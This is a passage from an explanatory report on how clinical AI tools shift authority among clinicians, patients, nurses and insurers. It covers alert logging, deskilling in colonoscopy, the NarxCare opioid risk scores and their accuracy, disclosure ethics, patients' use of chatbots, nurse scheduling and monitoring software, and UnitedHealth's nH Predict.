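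Logging probably raises D. Software that asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss an alert, as TREWS does, creates a record of who disagreed with it. Suppose a physician dismisses 200 alerts and is right about 196. Hospitals tend to review charts when a patient comes to harm, so reviewers will see the four mistakes but few of the 196 correct dismissals. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) reports physicians' fears that AI could be used to audit past records for errors. These fears do not show that logging makes clinicians comply more often.

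A log can also protect staff. If it records the reason for each override, a hospital can see that a tool keeps wrongly flagging patients with leukaemia and correct the tool. Duke had a count of how often staff cancelled its old pop-ups, and it replaced them.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians need enough skill to notice that a model is wrong before they can override it. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, said in the Becker's article that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians who get less practice because a model does the work may also become worse at checking it.

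The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors judge its quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021. The centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist. Among examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change to 22.4% of 648 after it, or 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. The endoscopists were experienced, and the researchers had expected experience to protect them.

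Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this was the first real-world evidence that might indicate such a loss of skill. But the main comparison is between two periods, so the random assignment does not help with it. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The heavier workload alone could have left doctors tired or hurried enough to miss more growths.

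The results with AI give this objection some support. Scimex reports a detection rate of 25.3% in the 734 AI-assisted examinations, below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had the tool. Something other than lost skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection in both groups. The fall was also larger in centres that started with higher rates, which chance alone would tend to produce, since unusually high figures usually drop back. Other researchers who followed endoscopists for longer reported no sign of lost skill, though they also want larger studies.

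Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, argues that if the effect is real, earlier trials that found AI helped may have overstated the benefit. Those trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, and regular use of AI may already have weakened the skills of the second group.

Clinicians' loss of skill matters less if the AI is always available and nearly always right. It matters most when the system is down, or when a model performs badly on a patient and a clinician must notice. Clinicians will have had the least practice for those cases, but will still be held responsible for the result.

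### Who gives way when colleagues disagree

Researchers know much less about how models affect authority between colleagues than about how individuals respond to advice. Grosser and colleagues looked for interview studies and similar research on AI and physicians' autonomy published before November 2023. They screened 369 studies and kept seven. Only one had recruited people who had used medical AI, and the others mostly showed participants written scenarios or videos.

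The review sorted its findings using an older scheme that divides physicians' autonomy into seven parts, including control over diagnosis, over the evaluation of care and over other professionals. Only two studies dealt with direct control over colleagues. In one, with 45 physicians in India and Singapore, senior physicians said they would encourage juniors to use AI. In the other, 12 Italian radiologists feared losing authority to other clinicians but not to non-clinical staff. The review did not include the Duke interviews, which describe this kind of authority in more detail but come from a single hospital.

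The results on clinical decisions were mixed. Some physicians thought AI would limit their freedom, and others thought it would make less experienced doctors more confident in their own decisions. The studies reported only harmful legal consequences.

The 2026 studies also rely mainly on participants' expectations. In Sengul and colleagues' Istanbul study, 92% of the nurses had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. The nurses were given a scenario about authority within the team, but the published themes are mostly about nurses and machines. One nurse did touch on rank when explaining why staff would not simply obey an AI: "We do not directly follow even what doctors say; we question some things."

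Mache and colleagues also asked about collaboration between professions. They found that physicians and nurses mostly agreed, though physicians talked more about accountability and nurses more about having to step in when something goes wrong. They do not report who would prevail if a nurse wanted to stop an action that a physician had let the AI take. The argument at St. Rose was between two nurses of different rank, so a review of physicians' autonomy would not have covered it.

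## Patients: risk scores, consent and their own AI tools

The nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient could see the alert he disagreed with, but patients often can't see the scores that affect their care and may not know they exist. This matters a great deal in pain treatment, where no test measures pain directly and a doctor or pharmacist has to decide whether to believe the patient.

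### From pharmacy records to an opioid score

American pharmacies report the opioids, sedatives and stimulants they dispense to a state database called a prescription drug monitoring programme. The company Bamboo Health sells software called NarxCare that turns these records into scores. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it. State law often requires prescribers to check the database before they prescribe, so doctors in states that use NarxCare may see the scores during that check.

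Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes two kinds of score. One is the Narx Score, which summarises a patient's exposure to one type of drug. The software totals the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over the past two months, six months, year and two years. It converts each total to a rank from 0 to 99 against other people in the state's database, averages each measure's ranks across the four periods, then takes a weighted average of the four measures. The manual includes a worked example for opioids.

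| Measure | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The software then puts the number of active prescriptions, here 2, at the end, so the doctor sees 632.

If the same patient had received the same doses from one doctor and one pharmacy, the score would be 35 instead of 63. By the manual's reference tables, the average ranks for prescribers and pharmacies would fall to about 11 and 16, and the overlap would be zero because the software counts overlaps only between different prescribers. Much of the score therefore depends on how a patient gets care. The manual acknowledges that a patient may have many prescribers because a clinic rotates its staff, or because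 only urgent care centres and emergency departments will see them. The default warnings in Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) still included one for more than five prescribers in a year.

The second number, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 000 to 999 and comes from a statistical model with ten inputs. The developers trained it on data from more than 5,000 people who had died of an accidental overdose in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, and 500,000 patients who had not. A history of taking medication for opioid addiction has the most weight, at about 30% of the total. Next, at 19%, is the number of "high-risk" prescriptions, which include buprenorphine, one of the main drugs for treating opioid addiction. Treatment with buprenorphine can therefore raise a patient's score through both inputs. Being male counts for 16%. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old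 man whose only recorded drug is one testosterone prescription scores 320.

Bamboo Health says that the score does not predict whether anyone will overdose and should never be the only reason for giving or refusing a drug. But the score has been called the "Overdose Risk Score", and *About NarxCare*, an earlier patient sheet the company issued as Appriss Health, describes it as corresponding to a patient's risk of unintentional overdose. A busy pharmacist will probably read the score as a measure of that risk.

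### How accurate the scores are

Bamboo Health reports that the score has a precision (positive predictive value) of 73%, which sounds as though nearly three in four flagged patients die of an overdose. The figure comes from a test on about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not, in a state whose data the developers had not used for training. The last column is calculated from the manual's counts by score.

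| Overdose Risk Score | Died | Did not die | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 20 | 5,500 | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 80 | 5,700 | 1.4% |
| 300–399 | 180 | 13,100 | 1.4% |
| 400–499 | 90 | 5,200 | 1.7% |
| 500–999 | 30 | 1,700 | 1.7% |

Fewer than 2% of the patients in the highest band had died, and the score barely distinguishes between patients above 200. The reported precision of 73% appears to assume that half of the patients had died. With the reported sensitivity of 75%, and with 73% of survivors correctly left unflagged, the model would flag 75 of 100 people who died and 27 of 100 survivors, and 75 out of 102 is about 73%. At the same rates, the actual mix of 400 deaths and 31,200 survivors would give a precision of about 3%. The counts in the table give only 1.5%, because a cut-off of 300 catches the same 75% of deaths but flags 20,000 survivors. Precision would be lower still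 in a clinic, because overdose deaths are rarer among ordinary patients.

Outside researchers have had trouble checking the tool. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) built similar models from Bamboo Health's published description, using California's database and a large set of insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against the 0.75 they took as the company's benchmark. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its data. A test sample with an artificially high share of deaths would also explain much of the gap. The comparison is loose because their models predicted addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses instead of deaths.

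In *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*, Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023) review a study that compared NarxCare scores with patients' answers to a standard questionnaire on drug use. It found 17% false positives and 13% false negatives. Falsely high scores were most common among patients who were in more severe pain, widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. Another study they cite found that 20% of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor shopping" had cancer, which often requires seeing several specialists.

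Epic, which makes the sepsis model discussed earlier, also sells an opioid score meant to find people who need treatment for addiction. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested it on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. It ranked patients well, with a C statistic of 0.815, but only 6.9% of those it flagged went on to have an overdose or an addiction diagnosis. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports that the score flagged 185 of the more than 2,000 patients who had one of these outcomes. By these figures, about 2,500 people were labelled high-risk but had neither outcome.

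A score can still be useful if staff respond to it with help. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) contrast NarxCare, whose effect on patients nobody had evaluated, with STORM, a tool the US veterans' health service built for its patients. STORM estimates the risk of overdose or suicide, and staff review the cases with the highest scores and consider a list of protective steps. Researchers tested it in a randomised rollout, and veterans whose scores triggered a compulsory review were 22% less likely to die over the following four months. However, STORM predicts less accurately for veterans who are older, female or not White.

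### Refusals of care

In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman known as Kathryn while she was still in severe pain. A staff member had told her she did not realise "how high some risk scores are" in her chart. Pharmacies also turned her away. Kathryn said she had never misused drugs. Maia Szalavitz reported in Wired that the scores were probably high because a vet had prescribed controlled drugs for Kathryn's two sick dogs, and the prescriptions were recorded under her name.

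Bamboo Health's advice to patients would have helped Kathryn only a little. Patients cannot open NarxCare, but they can request a copy of their prescription record from the state, ask the record's administrator to correct mistakes, and complain to the state medical board. Kathryn's record may have contained no mistakes, since she had collected the drugs. She could have explained her dogs' prescriptions to a doctor who asked, but she first had to learn that a score existed.

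It is hard to say how common such refusals are. In interviews that predate much of NarxCare's spread, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients whose prescription records worried them, except for acute conditions they could verify. McElfresh and colleagues cite clinicians who discharged patients from their practices on the same basis. Prescription records therefore lead to some refusals, but we can't tell from these accounts how many more the scores cause. Some of the refusals may also have protected patients from dangerous drug combinations.

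Buonora and colleagues point out that abruptly cutting a patient's opioids, or dropping the patient, is associated with a higher risk of overdose. A false alarm from this score can therefore contribute to the overdoses it is meant to prevent.

People are also finding new uses for NarxCare overdose risk scores. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100* reports that patients who scored 500 or more before a hip replacement had about four times the odds of not having a meaningful improvement in pain as patients who scored 0. A surgeon could use that finding to plan extra support for high-scoring patients or to turn them away.

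### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when people are believed less than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that opioid risk scores cause it. A doctor who sees a broken bone on an X-ray doesn't need to judge whether the patient is honest about the pain, but with chronic pain the patient's account may be the only evidence. The doctor then looks for signs that the patient is trustworthy, and the score becomes one of them.

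Pozzi thinks a risk score is a bad reason to disbelieve a patient. The score reflects patterns among large numbers of people, and a pattern that holds for a group may not hold for a particular patient. Pozzi accepts that doctors may doubt patients when they have good reason to.

A biased doctor can do the same thing, but Pozzi considers the score worse because colleagues can spot and correct one doctor's prejudice, whereas every doctor and pharmacist the patient visits sees the same score. Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum". *Automated opioid risk scores*, a companion paper, adds that patients can suffer a second wrong when they lack the means to understand what is happening to them. Kathryn's confusion about why staff had stopped believing her seems to be an example.

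Parts of this argument are out of date. Pozzi relied on reports that such systems draw on criminal history and past trauma, and that the company would not reveal its inputs. CSAM (2022), a society of California addiction doctors, quoted a similar complaint in a letter to the state. Bamboo Health has since published the inputs and weights, and says that NarxCare has never contained criminal records. Fricker's definition also requires prejudice about identity, and counting a patient's pharmacies is not obviously prejudice of that kind. However, the model raises a patient's score for being a man, which applies a judgement about a group to an individual.

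The main reply is that unaided clinicians already discount some patients more than others. Gillett objects that Pozzi's argument idealises ordinary practice, and Pozzi responds that this was never the intention. Pozzi's original paper cites evidence that clinicians underestimate women's pain more often than men's and undertreat Black patients because of false beliefs about how much pain they can bear. Not every generalisation is unfair, however, and *Patients, clinicians and open notes* observes that doctors could not diagnose illness without reliable generalisations about how it presents.

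A low risk score could help a patient whom a prejudiced doctor distrusts, if the doctor takes it seriously, but it could also hurt a patient who needs care. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical case in which a suicidal patient asks for urgent care, and staff send the patient away because a model rates the risk as low.

To find out whether scores reduce or worsen inequality in which patients are believed, researchers would need to compare who gets pain treatment with and without the score, by sex, race and disability. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of how NarxCare performs in different groups, so Pozzi's claim that it deepens existing inequality remains plausible but unproven. The argument about contesting the score is stronger because it depends on who can see and change the score.

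### Whether clinicians must disclose a model

Many ethicists hold that clinicians have a duty to tell patients when a model has informed their care. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects the duty for tools that only advise a clinician. But Hatherley has also argued, in *Data over dialogue*, that the technology is more likely to damage trust between clinicians and patients than to restore it.

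One argument for the duty to disclose is that models carry risks, such as bias or poor performance in a new hospital, which patients should be able to accept or refuse. Hatherley answers that a hospital should fix an unsafe tool, restrict it or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility to them from the hospital and developer. Clinicians also have biases, which nobody expects them to disclose before an examination.

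Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse care that involves AI, because they may reasonably worry about how the technology will change society. Patients can use this right only if they know that AI is involved. Hatherley thinks the right is far too broad, since people also have reasonable worries about managed care but cannot opt out of it. Once manufacturers build models into X-ray machines, hospitals would have to keep separate machines for patients who refuse.

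Findley and colleagues argue instead that clinicians must disclose whatever would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley replies with the legal scholar Glenn Cohen's analogy that doctors already base their advice on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without listing these sources. Hatherley also argues that patients' preferences alone cannot create a duty to disclose, because then a gay doctor in a homophobic society would have to disclose being gay.

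The last argument is that a tool may contain values the patient does not share. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to make it more comfortable, and a patient might prefer comfort. Hatherley says that textbooks contain values too, and that the remedy is for the doctor to know the tool's values and discuss the options properly. A hospital could also use disclosure to avoid blame when its software caused harm, by claiming that it had done its duty by mentioning the software.

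These replies work best for a tool that resembles a textbook. An opioid score, though, is a claim about one patient, who may know that it rests on a mistake. Telling Kathryn about the score would have let her mention the dogs. Hatherley could fairly respond that the real fault was discharging her because of a score, but patients who do not know about a score cannot object to its misuse. Pozzi notes reports of patients who were refused medication without learning that a score was involved.

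Hatherley also calls patients' aversion to algorithms irrational. That is fair when the algorithm outperforms the doctor, but less fair to a patient who distrusts a score when fewer than 2% of the people in its top band are true cases. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for tools that judge a patient's honesty or behaviour, and much weaker for software that sharpens a scan.

A hospital could also publish which machine learning tools it uses without asking patients for consent at every appointment. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness* (2024) argues that institutional secrecy can itself make a hospital less trustworthy and lead to testimonial injustice. Several governments now require some form of notice.

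Surveys suggest that patients are uneasy about AI in their care. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Nong and Platt (2025) found that about two-thirds had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Members of the public interviewed for *Cautious optimism* worried about over-reliance on the technology and about people not being believed. In an experiment at Duke, people slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written them. Hatherley is right that these findings don't settle what clinicians owe patients, but they do suggest that not disclosing AI use is a poor way to keep patients' trust.

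### Patients with chatbots of their own

Patients can now consult a model without asking anyone's permission. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, and that about 70% of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high numbers, but independent polls also show wide use. KFF found in 2024 that 17% of American adults, and 25% of those under 30, consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month.

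Patients' own AI tools change the balance of power in the consulting room. A patient can paste a test result into a chatbot, ask what else might explain it and arrive with a list of questions. A patient who suspects that an opioid risk score led to a refusal can ask a chatbot to explain NarxCare's published weights, but still cannot see the score.

The quality of the advice depends on the patient as well as the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in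 fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group at choosing where to go.

People left out important symptoms when talking to the chatbots, and they often failed to pick the right condition from the several a chatbot had mentioned. When two users described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The models, which included GPT-4o, were much less capable than current ones. But they already answered correctly when given the whole case, so newer models will help ordinary users mainly by asking better questions.

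In a 2025 experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 300 people could not reliably tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and they trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. A patient who relies on AI can therefore challenge a correct diagnosis as confidently as a wrong one.

Researchers know less about how clinicians respond. The Columbia study described earlier found that physicians defer more to AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own view, as happens when a patient opens a visit with a chatbot's diagnosis. This deference helps the patient if the doctor would otherwise have overlooked something, and harms the patient if the chatbot is wrong. Patients might also lose the credibility they hoped to gain if the clinician treats the chatbot's diagnosis as a sign that they are anxious or difficult.

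Patients may gain most from their own AI tools when they appeal insurers' denials, because an appeal letter can succeed without the patient having to make a diagnosis. KFF found that insurers selling plans on the federal marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, although insurers reversed 44% of the appealed decisions. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed. Still, if patients with 1,000 denied claims raised their appeals from 10 to 100 and won only a quarter of the extra 90, they would win about 27 appeals instead of 4. Free services such as Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance use AI to draft the letters, which removes much of the work that deters people, though insurers have automated tools too.

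Patients are more likely to gain from AI tools if they can describe their illness clearly, have copies of their records and have time to check an answer. They gain less if they lack a reliable connection, are too ill to type, or use a language or dialect that the models handle badly. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review, reports concerns that biased chatbots could give less weight to what some users say, and that people who turn to a chatbot in place of human conversation may feel unheard and lose confidence in their own judgement. For anyone with a high opioid score, a well-argued letter from a chatbot does not change the score that the next pharmacist sees.

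## Staffing scores, staff monitoring and insurance decisions

Hospitals and insurers use software to decide how many nurses work a shift, how long a nurse may stay on the phone and how many days in a nursing facility a policy will cover. A sepsis alert reaches someone who can go and look at the patient, but the people who make these decisions seldom meet the patient. A nurse or patient who disagrees has to find out who decided, then argue against a number they may not be able to see or check.

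### From acuity scores to nurses on a shift

A patient-acuity score estimates how much nursing care a patient needs. In older systems a nurse rated each patient on a short scale. Newer ones can calculate the score from the electronic record, using entries such as medicines given, wound dressings and whether the patient can walk to the bathroom. The software converts each entry into points or minutes, adds them up across the ward and divides by the care one nurse can give:

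nurses needed = total scored minutes of care ÷ minutes of care one nurse can give in a shift

In a hypothetical ward with 24 patients, each nurse works a 12-hour shift and can give 600 minutes of care, because breaks, handover and paperwork take the other two hours. The staffing score counts physical tasks but not the time a nurse spends teaching or comforting a patient.

| Patients | Number | Scored minutes each | Teaching and comfort each | Scored total | Unscored total |
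|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering steadily | 12 | 90 | 15 | 1,080 | 180 |
| Going home today | 6 | 60 | 60 | 360 | 360 |
| Very ill and mostly asleep | 6 | 260 | 10 | 1,560 | 60 |
| Whole ward | 24 | | | 3,000 | 600 |

Staffing by the score gives 5 nurses (3,000 ÷ 600 minutes), but the work requires 6 (3,600 ÷ 600). With five, each nurse has 720 minutes of work in a 720-minute shift, leaving no time for a break or a handover. The nurses will probably cut the unscored work. The patients going home lose the most, because the score leaves out half of the care they need but only about 4% of the care the very ill patients need.

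The record will then seem to confirm the score. Five nurses completed every scored task, so a manager sees no sign in the data that the ward needed a sixth nurse. If developers train the next version on those shifts, it will learn that five is enough. The hospital could add teaching to the score, but nurses would have to record it, and at two minutes an entry, 24 entries take 48 minutes. If recording more conversations brings in more staff, nurses also have a reason to record more of them, just as hospitals have a reason to record more diagnoses.

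Nurses can also use a score to argue for more staff. Michael Kennedy, a nurse, describes losing the means to do so in *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, written with Isobel Cockerell for Coda Story. Kennedy's hospital brought in a system that scored patients on "a scale of one to infinity" instead of rating their needs as low, medium or high. Nurses could no longer use a score to argue that a patient was too sick for them to care for anyone else. Kennedy's colleagues could not interpret the scale and felt that the hospital had designed it to keep them out of staffing decisions, although an open-ended scale may suit a manager planning staff for a whole hospital.

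Nurses usually appeal a staffing score to the charge nurse or unit manager, who may have no power to change it. In a 2024 union survey described by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used software to predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not adjust the scores to reflect their own judgement. Not all of those scores are used for staffing, and nurses with complaints may be more likely to answer a union survey.

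### HCA's scheduling software

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, schedules nurses with Timpani, a tool it developed with the data company Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Wired, reports that HCA has introduced Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Nurses enter the shifts they want and the days they need off, and the software produces a schedule. A nurse who dislikes the schedule can look for a colleague to swap with or appeal to a manager.

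Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, told Wired that over four months she had requested 50 shifts and that Timpani had given her different ones more than half the time. Five nurses at other locations had similar complaints. They said Timpani often scheduled too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays. Retzloff described recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, so she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided them through milder cases.

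The refused requests are weak evidence against the software, since somebody has to work on Sundays and a human scheduler would also turn nurses down. To judge the software on this point, one would need to know how often nurses got their preferred shifts before Timpani. The shifts full of junior nurses are a more serious problem, because a shift with the right number of people can still be unsafe.

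HCA Healthcare says that nursing leaders make the final decisions. In the company's own magazine, Kalli Lynch, who coordinates a neonatal intensive care unit, calls the tool user-friendly and says it makes it easier to enter preferences, change schedules and pick up extra shifts. According to the magazine, her team is relatively small and scheduling gets harder as teams grow, so her experience may not apply to a large unit.

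### What the AI Now Institute found, and how

The most detailed recent account of nurses' experience with these tools is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published in November by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It lists the AI tools a nurse meets in a typical day and examines three closely: Timpani, Oxevision (a camera system that detects a patient's movements, pulse and breathing from a distance) and Epic's charting software. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real accounts. She spends a week looking for someone who could override the scheduling system, then works a shift she had asked not to work.

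A summary by the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), reports that the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, then a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. Participants said that Timpani had scheduled one run of six consecutive shifts, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common such experiences are, or how they differ between types of hospital.

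The report's standpoint affects what it looks for. Wells and Park call "AI" a marketing term and argue that checking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks is not enough, because AI companies also change who holds power. They reject the common claim of a nursing shortage and blame hospitals for cutting staff to save money. The choice of participants reflects the same standpoint. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* notes that most other American unions have asked for a say in how employers introduce AI rather than opposing the technology itself. A nurse who liked Timpani was unlikely to be in these focus groups.

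HCA replied that nobody can measure the software's performance from the opinions of 16 union members, and that the tool has saved nursing managers a great deal of time. The first point is fair, but 16 nurses can still establish that particular failures happened, and HCA has the data to show whether they are typical. It could publish how many requested shifts nurses received, and how often units fell below their staffing targets, before and after Timpani arrived. Some of the managers' work may also have shifted to nurses, since those who spoke to Wired said they now spend longer trading shifts and appealing schedules.

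### Virtual nurses and notes to check

In Susan's story, a "virtual nurse", who watches patients' rooms through a camera, interrupts her while she is checking one patient and sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. At Duke, a remote nurse with an alert had to persuade a senior doctor, but here the remote nurse directs another nurse.

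The evidence in favour of virtual nursing comes mostly from hospitals that use it. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025) reports that Henry Ford Health in Michigan tried virtual nurses for eight months at one hospital. They helped with admission and discharge paperwork and safety checks, and used a system that warns of possible falls. According to Henry Ford, stays on these units were 10.2% shorter, patients were happier with their care, and overtime and staff turnover were lower. Hospitals often choose willing units for a pilot, and the report does not describe a comparison group. Shorter stays may also mean the hospital pays for fewer days of staffing, so bedside nurses' work does not necessarily get lighter.

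Charting tools are meant to cut the hours that nurses spend typing. They work like the AI scribes that physicians use, and the nurse checks each draft. According to OR Manager (2025), leaders at the hospital group Mercy spent about a year adapting the tool for nurses, who had to learn to describe their work aloud as they did it. Saying that a patient's "pulses are palpable" was too vague, because the software required the location, such as the wrist or foot. Mercy's chief nurse said that people who become nurses for the personal contact may not take easily to narrating each task.

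In an invented example, a nurse takes five minutes to type a note and two minutes to check a draft, so the tool seems to save three minutes. If narrating adds one minute, and one draft in ten contains an error that takes six minutes to correct, the true saving is 5 − 2 − 1 − 0.6, or 1.4 minutes. Over 30 notes the nurse gains 42 minutes, but a manager who counts only typing and checking expects 90. If the manager assigns each nurse more patients based on the 90-minute figure, nurses will have less time to check drafts, and more errors will stay in the record.

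*AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an opinion piece in Fierce Healthcare from the hospital group Advocate Health, says that more than 80% of nurses reported meaningful time savings and that after-hours charting fell. Advocate credits these gains to nurses' part in designing the tool, and it requires the nurse who gave the care to review and edit every draft. This rule protects patients but also makes the nurse answerable for the software's errors. Wells and Park found that hospitals often give nurses no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

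### Timed calls at Kaiser

Software that records nurses' work can also grade it. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was tracked. The most detailed complaints come from nurses who answer advice calls for Kaiser Permanente, a health system that serves about 12 million Americans.

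In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser nurses said that managers routinely criticise nurses or summon them to performance meetings for spending more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counts towards a monthly score. Other software tries to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive or answering too slowly, and AI systems have rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice.

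Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, knowing that managers could question her about the call. As a steward, she has also accompanied colleagues to meetings where reviewers found nothing wrong with a call except its length. Another nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of a reprimand. By these nurses' account, Kaiser's score counts this kind of care against them, whereas the ward in the acuity example lost it because the score left it out.

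Kaiser told The Markup that it does not judge staff by their average call length or enforce targets for call time. It said that its contact-centre tools support quality checks and that people oversee them. It declined to give details of its internal systems, citing security.

One long call should barely change a monthly average. If a nurse takes 500 calls a month averaging 12 minutes, a single 65-minute call raises the average by about six seconds. If nurses are right that managers question them about long calls, managers must be looking at individual calls or at much shorter periods. Kaiser's statement would be literally true if managers raised call length in meetings without including it in a formal assessment, but the nurses say it does affect their scores. Sanchez has not seen anyone fired for long calls, but she worries that the pressure will push nurses to leave or retire early. A nurse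 can appeal in the performance meeting itself, with a union steward present.

### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx employed 12 utilisation review nurses, who read patients' records and showed insurers that the care was medically necessary and should be covered. In February 2026 the nurses returned from a long strike over their contract and found they had to use software from Datavant, which speeds up sending patient information to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at the hospital for almost 40 years, thought the software would help clear the backlog from the strike. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), managers told the nurses to keep using it after the backlog had gone. In July the hospital laid off all 12 nurses.

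TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports the nurses' union's claim that AI replaced 12 nurses at Montefiore, in breach of the contract the nurses had just won. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". It describes Datavant's tools as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, but did not address whether they use AI.

The two sides partly disagree about what the job was. If utilisation review is mostly sending documents, software could do much of it. Shuler says it often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge plans, and an insurer's reviewer who doubts that a patient needs another night in hospital may need to hear from somebody who understands the case. Montefiore could test this by comparing how often insurers refused payment before and after July. If refusals rose, the hospital saved on salaries but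 lost some of its ability to argue for its patients.

### How nH Predict estimated a nursing-home stay

Insurers have automated part of their side of that argument. The best-known example is nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth Group, which runs the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

Many older patients move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and therapy while they recover. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives the average Medicare payment for such a stay as $16,000 in 2023, so insurers have a strong interest in how long it lasts. In 2023, the medical news outlet STAT reported that the nH Predict tool compared details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of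 about six million earlier patients. It then estimated how many days the patient would need, which gave a target date for leaving.

An estimate of this kind can be accurate on average and still make a poor limit on coverage. Suppose five similar patients needed 10, 14, 16, 20 and 30 days of care, an average of 18. If an insurer stopped paying at 18 days, the three who recovered sooner would be unaffected, but the other two would lose 2 and 12 days of care they needed. Past stays are also an imperfect label for how much care patients needed, because some patients may have left when their coverage ended. If an insurer enforces the estimates, the next set of records will contain shorter stays.

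In November 2023 the estates of two policyholders sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota and asked to represent others. They allege that the company used nH Predict's estimates to end coverage against the advice of patients' physicians. One of the two policyholders, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family paid for his care until he died about a year later. STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours on a 20-day estimate.

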